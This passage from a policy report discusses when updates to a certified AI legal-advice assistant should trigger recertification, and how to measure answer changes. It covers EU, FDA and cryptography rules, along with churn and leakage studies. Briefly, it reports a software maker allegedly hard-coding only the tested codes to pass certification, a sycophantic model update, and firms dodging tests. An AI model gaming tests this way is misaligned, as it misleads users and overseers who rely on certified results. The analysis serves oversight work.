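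They propose setting thresholds in advance for telling users about changes that are within the permitted limits but large enough to affect how far users should rely on the system. For the charity, the firm would have to track errors by subject, because the change doesn't show in the total. A useful threshold might be a doubling of the error rate on any one subject, if the firm tests enough questions on each to measure it. The notice could be one sentence telling advisers to start checking the deposit answers.

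## Which changes should require recertification

A notice to advisers is enough while the assistant stays within its limit. For more serious changes, the certifier needs recertification triggers, which are events or measurements that suspend a certificate until someone assesses the product again. A trigger can depend on the kind of change, its size, whether it goes beyond a plan the firm filed in advance, a reported failure, or the passing of time. Regulators use all five, and each lets some harmful changes through or catches some harmless ones.

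Recertification rules can require too much testing or too little. If every fortnightly edit by the tenants' firm required a full test, housing lawyers would have to spend 3,250 hours a year reading answers, nearly two people's full-time work. If only a new product name required one, the firm could replace the whole product under the same name and keep the certificate.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

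The EU AI Act sorts changes mainly by kind. Its strictest rules for products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that puts such a system on the market, called the provider, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), examines what happens when someone changes the system afterwards.

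Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the system stays with its current user.

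Article 25 determines who must recertify. If another company makes the substantial modification, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for instance by building a CV filter on a general chatbot.

These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to the European Commission. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set both dates when it took effect on 27 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European standards bodies had missed deadlines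 in April and August 2025.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification, which it lists in its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE still called them forthcoming in June 2026, and they don't seem to have come out by early December. The Commission's overview of the Act links to its guidelines on prohibited practices, general-purpose models and transparency, but to none on substantial modification. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, covers the topic in a section of its guide to conformity assessment.

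Without guidelines, it is unclear how certain an effect on compliance must be for a change to count. Under Article 3(23), a change counts if it affects compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble under which a change counts if it "may affect" compliance, with a new operating system as an example. Almost any edit to a language model's system prompt may affect accuracy, so the preamble's wording would require recertification after nearly every change. Under the article's wording, the provider has to know whether accuracy has changed, which it can learn only by testing. A certifier who copied the article would therefore still need a short test to decide when full retesting is needed.

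The Act also requires less of an assessor than a truthfulness certificate would. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, without an outside body. (The page still has the text from before the Omnibus amended this article.) The tenants' assistant probably isn't high-risk, since advice to private tenants is not an obvious fit for any of the listed areas. Its certifier could borrow the Act's definition but would have to apply it independently.

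### A swapped model and other unclear cases

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes probably count as a substantial modification if the original assessment covered none of them. Four smaller changes are harder to classify.

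| Change to the hiring software | Why it is unclear |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all its job vacancies | The function is the same, but it affects more people |
| HR retrains it regularly on the last twelve months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| HR lowers the shortlist cut-off and adjusts the scoring weights | No code or training data changes, but the risk may |
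| The vendor replaces the underlying general model with a newer one | Accuracy changes significantly, but the original assessment may have allowed for it |

The last row is the most common case for products like the tenants' assistant. Under the Act, the outcome depends on what the provider wrote down beforehand. If two vendors make the same replacement, with the same effect on accuracy, but only one had planned for it in its assessment, the other has made a substantial modification and must reassess its product. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice for providers, because a broad initial assessment means fewer reassessments later. Treating the vendors differently is reasonable if the one with the plan had also committed to a minimum accuracy and checked it. If its plan said only that it would keep the model up to date, the customers of both vendors face the same risk.

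CERRE recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count, as EU authorities already do for software in medical devices. It also proposes grouping changes by where they happen: in the model, in the surrounding system (including its prompts and tools), in the safeguards, or in who supervises it. With such lists, the tenants' firm could look up "new logo" or "new base model" without asking anyone. The lists would help less with changes between those two extremes. For example, sending the model three passages instead of ten can remove the one passage that contains an exception, even though it looks like a minor change to a setting.

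Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, a maker reassessing a modified product needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect, as CERRE explains. This works for a lift, because new doors don't weaken the cable, but it is much riskier for a fine-tuned model. Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts damaged its knowledge of related ones.

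Aviation has a useful rule for software that stays the same while its environment changes. Aircraft makers use tools such as code generators and automatic checkers to produce flight software. If a tool replaces a manual step and nobody verifies its output, the maker must qualify it by collecting evidence that it can be trusted for that job. The industry standard DO-178C sets this requirement, and its companion, DO-330, describes the method. The qualification applies to one aircraft project. To reuse the tool on another, the maker has to analyse what has changed in the tool and in the environment where it runs, and redo any work those changes affect. Under a similar rule, moving the tenants' assistant to a new host would require a check even if the firm copied every file exactly.

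### Thresholds on the size of a change

A size threshold is easier to apply than a list. The European Commission uses one to decide when a company that adapts somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model. This happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP).

A company that adapts a model often can't know how much computing power the original took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide for this, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the substitute figures as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for the most advanced ones.

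The warm models show how poorly this measure tracks accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 3,667 replies for two epochs. Suppose each reply, together with the conversation before it, came to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so for their largest open model, with 70 billion weights, the total is

3,667 × 1,000 × 2 × 6 × 70 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

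The lower of the two substitute thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations, so a firm could repeat the whole training more than 10,000 times before reaching it. Yet one round raised error rates by an average of 7 percentage points. By contrast, a company that used half the original computing power to teach a model Welsh would count as the provider of a new model, even if the training made the model more accurate.

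The Commission's threshold determines who has to write documentation and isn't meant to detect errors. Even a company above it has to document only its own changes and new training data. The Commission set it high so that most people who fine-tune models would have no such duties. The guidelines are also not binding. It would be a mistake to reuse the number for a truthfulness certificate just because it is official and easy to calculate.

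The threshold also doesn't apply to the company that made the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the developer does to it after that, including compressing it or merging it with other versions, belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. Under an earlier version of the guidelines, a developer's own modifications could have created a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. Under the final version, the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 and the version it replaced would most likely be one model.

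While the model stays "the same", the developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, for the most advanced models, assess serious risks throughout the model's life. This arrangement makes sense for a regulator who supervises the developer continuously, but a certifier who tested a model once has measured the falsehood rate of only that version.

A threshold on training also gives firms a reason to change their products without training. Few would do this to avoid the one-third rule, because few come near it. But suppose a certifier required a full test after any fine-tuning and none after a prompt edit. The tenants' firm could then get its friendly tone by adding a page of instructions and twenty sample answers to the system prompt, and release the change the same day without a test. A warm prompt would probably do less harm than warm fine-tuning, but nobody would have checked.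 A certifier should look at how the answers changed, whichever method the firm used.

Cryptography has the best-known percentage limit on changes. The US and Canadian governments jointly validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, against the US standard FIPS 140. If a vendor changes a validated module without affecting anything relevant to security, a laboratory can confirm this and the validation carries over. If the changes affect less than 30% of the module's security-relevant features, the laboratory tests the changed features and runs a standard set of regression tests to check that the rest still works. Larger changes need a full validation.

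A change to a small percentage of a system can still do great damage. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a free operating system, disabled a couple of lines in its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because a debugging program had complained about them. After that, the keys it generated varied only with a number that had at most 32,768 values, so an attacker could try them all. The output still looked random to ordinary tests, and nobody noticed the flaw until 2008. Debian's copy wasn't a FIPS-validated module, but any rule based on counting changed features would miss a change like this.

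The 30% limit works acceptably in cryptography because engineers can list a module's features and test most of them separately. An encryption routine also has one correct output for each input and key, so a laboratory can compare the results exactly. A language model has no list of features, so nobody can say what 30% of the features relevant to truthfulness would be. Any limit on the size of a change therefore has to apply to the model's measured answers, and it has to be tighter than AIUC's 10%.

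### Changes that a developer declares in advance

A certifier that can't judge a change by its type or size can ask the firm to describe planned changes in advance and show how it will test them. The AI Act allows this for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented don't count as substantial modifications. CERRE adds that the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

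The US rules for medical devices are more detailed. Congress gave the FDA the power to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022, three months after the agency closed its Pre-Cert pilot. In its December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of the modifications the company intends to make, such as extending software that reads scans to a new make of scanner.
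- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the company will release the update and inform users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, including their combined effect.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can make the listed modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If a modified version misses a pass mark, the company shouldn't release it under the plan. This arrangement ties each permitted change to a test, which the vague plan in CERRE's example didn't do, instead of relying on the agency's opinion of the company as Pre-Cert did.

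The tenants' firm could file the same kind of plan. It might list weekly additions to the library, corrections to the system prompt, and one change of base model a year, each with a set of test questions, a pass mark and a named person who approves the release. The plan would cover only the listed changes, so the firm would need a new assessment if it later wanted the assistant to draft letters to landlords.

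The rules for medical devices and the AI Act both rely on a plan the developer writes in advance. The US rule for health-record software is lighter and relies on the developer's account of changes it has already made. Under the federal regulation 45 CFR 170.550, a newer version of a certified product can inherit its predecessor's certified status without retesting. The developer submits an attestation about the changes, and the certifier reviews it to decide whether any of them has harmed the certified functions. This is probably enough for most updates to a records system, because a developer usually knows whether it has changed, say, the part that exports a patient's file.

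The weakness of attestation is that the certifier sees only what the developer tells it. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a maker of health-record software, paid $155 million to settle US government allegations that it had obtained its certification falsely, in part by programming in only the drug codes that the certification test would use. The settlement resolved allegations only and concerned an initial certification, but an attestation about an update would be at least as easy to get wrong. A developer can also honestly but wrongly believe that a new version of a language model is no worse, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update. An attestation about truthfulness should therefore include the questions, the answers and the scores.

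### When an untouched system gets worse

A declared plan can also fail even when everyone follows it. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed on its own. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B advises on the anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm sooner for those patients. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's output.

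The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update is within A's declared change plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But suppose A used to overestimate the risk for elderly patients, and many of them now move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one. System C gives them the looser alarm setting, which C's vendor had tested on patients in A's old low-risk class, most of whom were younger. C may now warn too late about some of the elderly patients, although C itself hasn't changed. System D may also free up their beds too early.

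None of the four vendors has broken a rule, and CERRE finds no clear answer in the Act about who should reassess what. The Act also has few provisions on how companies in such a chain notify one another. A company that modifies another company's system doesn't appear to have a direct duty even to tell the original provider.

The tenants' assistant could be part of a similar chain if it uses another company's postcode tool to find out whether a tenant lives in England or Wales, where the housing laws differ. Suppose the tool's maker improves its handling of new postcodes, but the tool starts to place some border villages in the wrong country. The assistant will then give tenants there an accurate account of the wrong country's law. Nothing in the firm's configuration will have changed, except perhaps the tool's version number. The certificate should therefore list the outside tools that supply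 facts to the assistant, and the firm's contracts should require their makers to announce updates. If the postcode tool's maker refuses, the firm can test the tool every night on a few dozen postcodes with known answers.

CERRE reports that providers often send a random selection of users to an updated version to compare it with the current one, and that it is unclear whether the Act treats such a trial as research or as a release. A tenant who gets an answer from the trial version still sees the certificate's mark on the page, so the firm should either hide the mark from those users or count their answers in the falsehood rate.

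Small permitted updates can add up. If each of ten updates adds 0.1 percentage points to the falsehood rate, the rate rises from 1% to 2%, and no affordable test would detect any single increase. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has together become a substantial modification, although it wants regulators to weigh the extra burden on companies. CERRE's members include companies that would bear that burden, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the publication series. The burden on a certifier is modest, though, because it can cover all the updates by comparing the current version once with the version it originally tested.

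### Reported failures

Triggers based on changes miss failures that nobody expected, so a certifier also needs to hear from users. ISO/IEC 17065 already requires a product certifier to decide what to do about a certificate once it confirms that the product no longer meets its requirements. The certifier can add conditions, narrow the scope, suspend the certificate or withdraw it. The AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents, but a wrong answer about a deposit would rarely qualify.

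One false answer doesn't show that a certificate with a 2% limit is wrong, because the limit allows for some, so the certifier has to look at how often reports arrive. Suppose the tenants' assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and tenants report one falsehood in fifty. The certifier can then expect two reports a month at a falsehood rate of 1%, and six at 3%. If five reports in a month trigger a check, the certifier has about a 71% chance of catching a rise to 3% in the first month. If the rate stays at 1%, there will still be a false alarm about one month in twenty, which gives a roughly even chance of at least one a year. Five reports should therefore lead to a short test, not an immediate suspension.

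The limit on error reports has to grow with the number of tenants using the assistant. Twice as many tenants will report twice as many errors, so a fixed limit of five would penalise the firm for being popular. Firms could also reduce reports by making the complaint form hard to find. The certifier can avoid this by printing its own address next to the mark.

Even an honestly run reporting system misses errors that tenants never discover. Tenants who later see a lawyer are the most likely to notice an error, and they aren't typical. So a rise in reports is a good reason to test, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that the answers are true.

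The Commission can exempt an advanced model from the rules on systemic risk if the provider shows that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A truthfulness certificate needs the same condition. For example, it should lapse if the certifier learns that the test questions had leaked into the fine-tuning data, even if the assistant hasn't changed since the test.

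### Why a frozen product needs an expiry date

If the firm freezes the model, prompt, library and tools, no change to the system will trigger recertification, but more of its answers will still become false over time. If new laws and court rulings alter the right answer to 0.2% of tenants' questions each month, a falsehood rate of 1% on the test day reaches 2% after five months.

Real changes in housing law are less gradual. The British government set 1 May 2026 as the date the Renters' Rights Act would end "no-fault" evictions in England, which let landlords evict tenants without giving a reason. An assistant that passed a test in April, and that nobody updated afterwards, could have been wrong about new eviction notices from that date. The errors would count as negligent, since Parliament had passed the law months earlier.

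Even if the law stays the same, an assistant that is never updated can fail the negligence standard because improvements in competing systems have raised it. The assistant can also stop working because the supplier retires its model.

FIPS 140 validations last five years, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates last three, and AIUC-1 certificates last one, with quarterly tests. Five years is acceptable for encryption because the correct output for a given key never changes. A certificate for housing advice should probably last at most a year, and a sudden reform can make even a month too long.

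A fixed recertification date also makes a firm pay for a new test when neither the product nor the law has changed, and it is unlikely to catch short failures. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. An annual test on a randomly chosen day would have had less than a 1% chance of falling within those three days.

For a subject like housing law, the certifier can tie expiry to changes in the law as well as to a fixed period, because governments usually announce the starting date of a reform well in advance. The certificate can state that it expires after twelve months, or on the day a new tenancy statute takes effect unless the firm has already passed a test on the questions the statute affects. The firm then has a deadline it can plan for, and its tenants don't depend on somebody remembering to update the library.

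### A set of triggers for the tenants' assistant

The table combines these rules for the assistant. It is the author's illustration, and no certifier uses it. Its numbers are judgements that a certifier would need to adjust. A "short check" compares the new version's answers to a few dozen to a few hundred questions with those of the version the certifier tested. A "full test" uses the 500 questions behind the 2% limit.

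| Event | Basis of the trigger | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New logo, colours or opening hours | Kind of change | It continues, and the firm records the change |
| New documents from the official statute database | Declared plan | It continues, with a nightly check of the search |
| Edited prompt, filter or search setting | Kind of change | It continues if the new version passes a short check before release |
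| New fine-tuning or a new base model | Kind of change | The new version needs a full test before it can show the mark |
| Unannounced change by the host or large developer | Change outside the plan | The certifier suspends it until the assistant passes a short check |
| Update to an outside tool that supplies facts | Change elsewhere | It continues if a check of the tool's known answers succeeds |
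| The search finds the right passage for less than 90% of test questions | Measured size | The certifier suspends it until the firm repairs the search |
| Five confirmed reports per 10,000 answers in a month | Reported failure | The certifier runs a short check within two weeks |
| A new tenancy statute takes effect | Time and law | It expires that day unless the firm has passed a test on the affected questions |
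| The assistant starts drafting letters or covers another country | Purpose | The new function needs its own certificate |
| Twelve months pass, or the base model retires | Time | It expires |

The earlier forecast put the assistant over its limit at 84%, so the 90% figure for the search leaves some room. The row on unannounced changes is deliberately strict because the firm can't describe what changed, so nobody can choose the right questions. The strictness would give the firm a reason to use a dated snapshot or a supplier that announces its updates.

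The cost depends on how the firm organises its releases. Suppose that in one year it edits the prompt eight times, moves to a new base model once and prepares for one reform. Its lawyers read 50 answers for the short check on each edit and 150 for the reform. At 15 minutes an answer, the prompt edits take 100 hours and the reform 37.5. The new model and the annual renewal take 125 hours each, for a total of 387.5 hours, or nearly £39,000 at £100 an hour. If the firm groups its edits into four releases and changes the model at the same time as the annual renewal, the total falls to 212.5 hours.

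Grouping changes saves money but delays improvements, some of which are urgent. CERRE warns that an overly broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their products. If the firm discovers that its assistant gives the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, it should correct the answer that day and test afterwards. The cryptographic programme similarly offers a faster route to vendors who need to fix a publicly known security flaw. The certifier can allow urgent corrections without prior approval if the firm reports each one within a few days and changes nothing else at the same time.

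Most of the rows depend on the short check. If it misses a harmful prompt edit, the certificate stays on a product that no longer qualifies for it, and if it flags harmless rewording, the firm pays for full tests it doesn't need.

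## Testing whether an update changed the answers

A short check measures how an update changed the answers, so nobody has to decide whether a prompt edit is more serious than a new search setting. The certifier still has to choose what to count, and the usual counts can give very different results for the same update.

### Four ways to count a change

Suppose the tenants' firm updates its assistant to improve its answers about deposits. The certifier asks the old and new versions the same 100 questions, 20 of which are about deposits. The error rates in this invented example are far above a 2% limit so that the error counts are whole numbers.

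| Old answer → new answer | Deposits | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → still right | 14 | 70 | 84 |
| Right → false | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| False → right | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| False → a different false answer | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| False → the same false answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All questions | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Each version gives ten false answers, so the overall falsehood rate stays at 10% and does not reflect what changed. The update reduced false answers about deposits from six to one, but those on other subjects rose from four to nine.

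Researchers call a right answer that turns wrong a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the number of negative flips by the number of answers the old version got right, which here is 6 out of 90, or 6.7%. Churn, the share of all answers that changed for better or worse, is 14%. The developer declares which area the update is meant to affect, and leakage is the share of answers outside that area that changed. If the firm declared deposits, leakage is 9 out of 80, or 11%.

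A truthfulness certificate covers only the falsehood rate. If its limit were 10%, the certificate would still be true after this update, even for a charity whose advisers had learned to trust the eviction answers. The other counts are still useful to a certifier, partly because a program can count churn and leakage by comparing two sets of answers, without knowing which answers are right.

Churn also limits how much the falsehood rate can change, because an unchanged answer can't have become false unless the law changed. If the tested version had a rate of 1% and at most 0.5% of answers changed, the new version's rate is at most 1.5%, and no lawyer has to read the new answers to establish this. We can conclude much less from high churn, since a 14% figure could come entirely from corrected mistakes.

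### How often answers flip in real updates

Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Every update raised average accuracy but also turned some right answers wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as right, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

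Asking each question once can't distinguish such flips from chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each version the same 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a question as changed only if the difference exceeded the usual variation between runs. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, from 37.0% to 38.6%, but while 11.0% of questions reliably improved, 10.3% reliably got worse. Accuracy fell in physics and rose in law, economics and psychology. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but law, the subject a housing adviser would care about, was the one that got worse.

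When Cacioli asked the Llama models each question only once and took the most likely answer, the comparison missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. These models got more than half the questions wrong, so a good commercial model would probably change its answers to housing questions less often.

Predicting which answers will flip would save a lot of checking, but Sheng and Lu didn't find a quick method that works everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the two versions' probabilities had diverged often worked better on hard mathematics and code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had learned to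 answer.

Some changed answers are refusals. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that several newer models score lower on obscure facts than their predecessors, and that one likely reason is greater caution. When GPT-4.1 and its mini version failed to give the right answer to questions beyond their knowledge, they gave a wrong one 98% to 99% of the time. The small GPT-5 models did so only 3% to 4% of the time, because they mostly declined to answer. When a right answer becomes "I don't know", accuracy falls but the falsehood rate doesn't rise.

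### Declaring an area before training

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) is the most direct attempt to certify where an update acted. EU and US rules already accept some changes that a developer declares in advance, and Usama and Qadir looked for evidence that an update had stayed within its declaration. Tests of whether a host serves the advertised model don't provide that evidence, because any useful update would fail them.

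Their procedure has four steps:

- Before training, the developer describes the area the update should affect, such as "medical questions", and publishes a fingerprint of the description. The developer can't then redraw the area around whatever changed.
- After training, a program sends real questions to both versions. The questions need no correct answers attached.
- The program sets aside the questions inside the area and counts the rest on which the two versions chose different answers.
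- A statistical test decides whether leakage is below a stated limit.

Leakage here is a conditional probability:

leakage = P(the answer changes, given that the question is outside the declared area)

The developer must also report how much of the traffic the declared area covers, because declaring every question would reduce leakage to zero without giving a buyer any useful information.

Even an update that changed nothing would show some leakage. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial models can answer the same question differently even at temperature 0, a setting that should remove randomness. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers. Usama and Qadir measured this effect by running the old model twice with different batches. The two runs gave different answers to 0.71%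 of multiple-choice questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% for Llama-3.1-8B, so no certificate can guarantee leakage below these rates.

The floor consists almost entirely of questions on which the model gives two options nearly equal probability, so a tiny disturbance can swap them. Compression also mostly changes answers to close questions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model gave its top answer less than 70% probability on 16% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the answers that changed when engineers compressed it. Software that makes the arithmetic repeatable can remove the batching noise, but it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, down from the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported.

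### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir collected 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields, then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 examples for one narrow purpose. The medical and legal updates used exam-style questions from those fields. A "policy" update taught the model to file science and technology news under business, the kind of rule a company might adopt. The table shows one training run of each update.

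| Model and update | Leakage | Share of changes inside the declared area | Net accuracy change outside it | Answers outside it that switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 34% | +1.1 points | 7.7% |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 24% | +0.2 points | 7.4% |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 10% | −10.5 points | 18.0% |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 25% | +0.8 points | 12.6% |
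| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 22% | −0.5 points | 11.8% |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 8% | −11.0 points | 23.7% |

Across the domain and policy updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changes fell inside the declared area. The deposits example, with 5 of its 14 changes inside, would be at the top of that range. Outside their declared areas, the medical and legal updates changed net accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of answers switched between right and wrong. A certifier who compared only total scores would have missed these switches.

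The policy update caused so much leakage because the models learned the wrong rule. In the training examples, "business" was always option C, and more than four-fifths of the leaked changes on unrelated questions were switches to C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, which is still more than ten times the floor.

Larger models and public derivatives also leaked. On a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, medical updates leaked about 7% and policy updates about 14% to 15%, against a floor of 0.44%. Ten public fine-tuned models changed 6% to 14% of answers overall, but net accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, adapted for Russian, changed 14% of the answers to English questions.

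A developer could limit leakage by predicting where an update will act and declaring that whole area, but the area would be too broad for the declaration to be informative. A description of the update's subject predicted which answers outside that subject would change about as well as a coin toss. A quick trial run with a quarter of the training did much better, but keeping leakage under 5% would still have required declaring 19% to 40% of all traffic. An update to medical answers, for example, might have to be declared as one that may change a third of all answers.

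### A training remedy and its cost

Leakage closely followed the distance between the old and new models' probabilities on questions outside the area, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over 256 trained variants. The usual precautions, such as training less or shrinking the update afterwards, don't control that distance directly. They either left too much leakage or removed much of the change the developer wanted.

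Usama and Qadir control it with a method they call anchoring. During training, the program also shows the model ordinary questions from outside the declared area and adds a penalty whenever its probabilities move away from the old model's:

total loss = loss on the new examples + β × distance from the old model on the other questions

The weight β sets how strongly the penalty counts. The idea resembles the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect facts during fine-tuning. The penalty requires questions in the format users will send, but not their correct answers. General chat text barely helped.

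| Update | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, anchored (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Anchored training preserved all of the large policy change but only part of the small medical gain on Qwen. Over all 6,277 medical questions, ordinary training raised accuracy by 2.8 points and anchored training by 1.5 to 2.2. On Llama, the anchored models gained at least as much as the others. Anchoring failed on some models, and Mistral-7B didn't reach a certifiable level in most of the tests.

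The tenants' firm could use anchoring only if it controlled the training program, and it may not if it sends its examples to a hosted fine-tuning service. It could instead keep both versions of the model and send only deposit questions to the new one, so that its other answers don't change. Usama and Qadir tried this approach, using a language model to sort the questions. Leakage was zero by construction, but the sorter recognised only 63% to 77% of the questions that belonged to the update. With the same results, the firm would lose 10% to 25% of the intended change.

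### How many questions the certificate takes

Suppose the certifier fixes the number of questions beforehand and checks the results only once. If no answer changes during the test, 59 questions are enough to show with 95% confidence that leakage is at most 5%, by the same arithmetic as for clean training runs.

A firm will want to watch the results arrive and stop as soon as they look good, but each look gives the update another chance to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a limit of 2%, and recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five questions. The procedure wrongly certified 33% of these updates, when it should have certified about 5%.

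Their test stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how much better leakage rates from 0 to 100% explain the results, on average, than a rate of 5% does. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, so the tester can stop and certify as soon as it reaches 20.

When none of the first n answers has changed, a rate of q explains the results (1 − q)^n / 0.95^n times as well as 5% does. The average of (1 − q)^n over all rates is 1/(n + 1), so the score is

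1 / ((n + 1) × 0.95^n)

It reaches 20 when (n + 1) × 0.95^n is at most 0.05. This product is 0.0503 at 157 questions, slightly too high, and 0.048 at 158. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires 99 extra questions. If the certifier commits to the 5% limit in advance, Usama and Qadir's one-sided test requires at most 72 questions.

Real updates change a few answers they weren't meant to, so certifying them takes more questions. The six anchored medical, legal and policy updates qualified for a 5% certificate after 200 to 1,750 questions, and the results held up on questions that Usama and Qadir had kept back. None of the updates trained with the standard fine-tuning recipe qualified. A firm with a busy assistant logs 1,750 questions in a day or two, and a program compares the answers.

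Certifying each update separately doesn't protect a product for long, because leakage from successive updates can add up. After 20 updates at 5% each, the combined limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Usama and Qadir trained one Qwen model on four tasks in a row and found that 19.0% of the answers outside all the declared areas had changed from the original. With anchoring, 4.3% had changed. Adding up the four certificates gave a bound of 12.0%, while comparing the last version directly with the first gave a bound of 5.2%. This is another reason to compare the current assistant with the version the certifier tested.

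### Limits of the leakage test

These certificates cover answers that a program can compare exactly, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. They also worked fairly well when the models wrote out their answers to the same questions. For short factual answers, the floor rose to about 5%.

The method failed on open-ended chat replies, which are the kind the tenants' assistant writes. Usama and Qadir took 2,000 opening messages from real conversations and had another language model judge whether two replies had the same substance. Changing only the batch size altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's replies and 11% of Llama's. Ordinary updates altered 40% to 51%, and anchored ones 23% to 36%. No update could be certified at 5%, or even at 10%.

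An average can also hide severe damage to a subject. One anchored update, which taught Qwen false "corrections" to facts, leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about nine in ten answers to questions about related subjects. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring and certifying important subjects separately.

The same problem arises when only the document collection changes. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) asked a question-answering system each question twice before and twice after enlarging its collection, to separate lasting changes from noise. On one dataset, 40 answers showed lasting changes. Exact-match scoring missed 35 of these changes because neither the old nor the new answers matched the expected wording.

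Leakage measures how much an update changes answers outside its area, whether or not they become more accurate. The medical update on Qwen made those answers slightly more accurate, and every improvement counted as leakage. If a model gave the wrong notice period before an update and still gives it afterwards, that answer adds no leakage, so someone still has to judge whether the answers are right.

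### Tests that also judge truth

Three other methods from 2026 use human judgement, but they need different amounts of it. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a procedure for certifying that an update has not lowered average accuracy by more than a set tolerance. It runs both versions on live questions and first measures churn, the share of questions on which they disagree. If churn is provably below the tolerance, accuracy can't have dropped by more than that, and the update passes without anyone judging an answer. Otherwise, people judge a sample of the questions on which the versions disagree.

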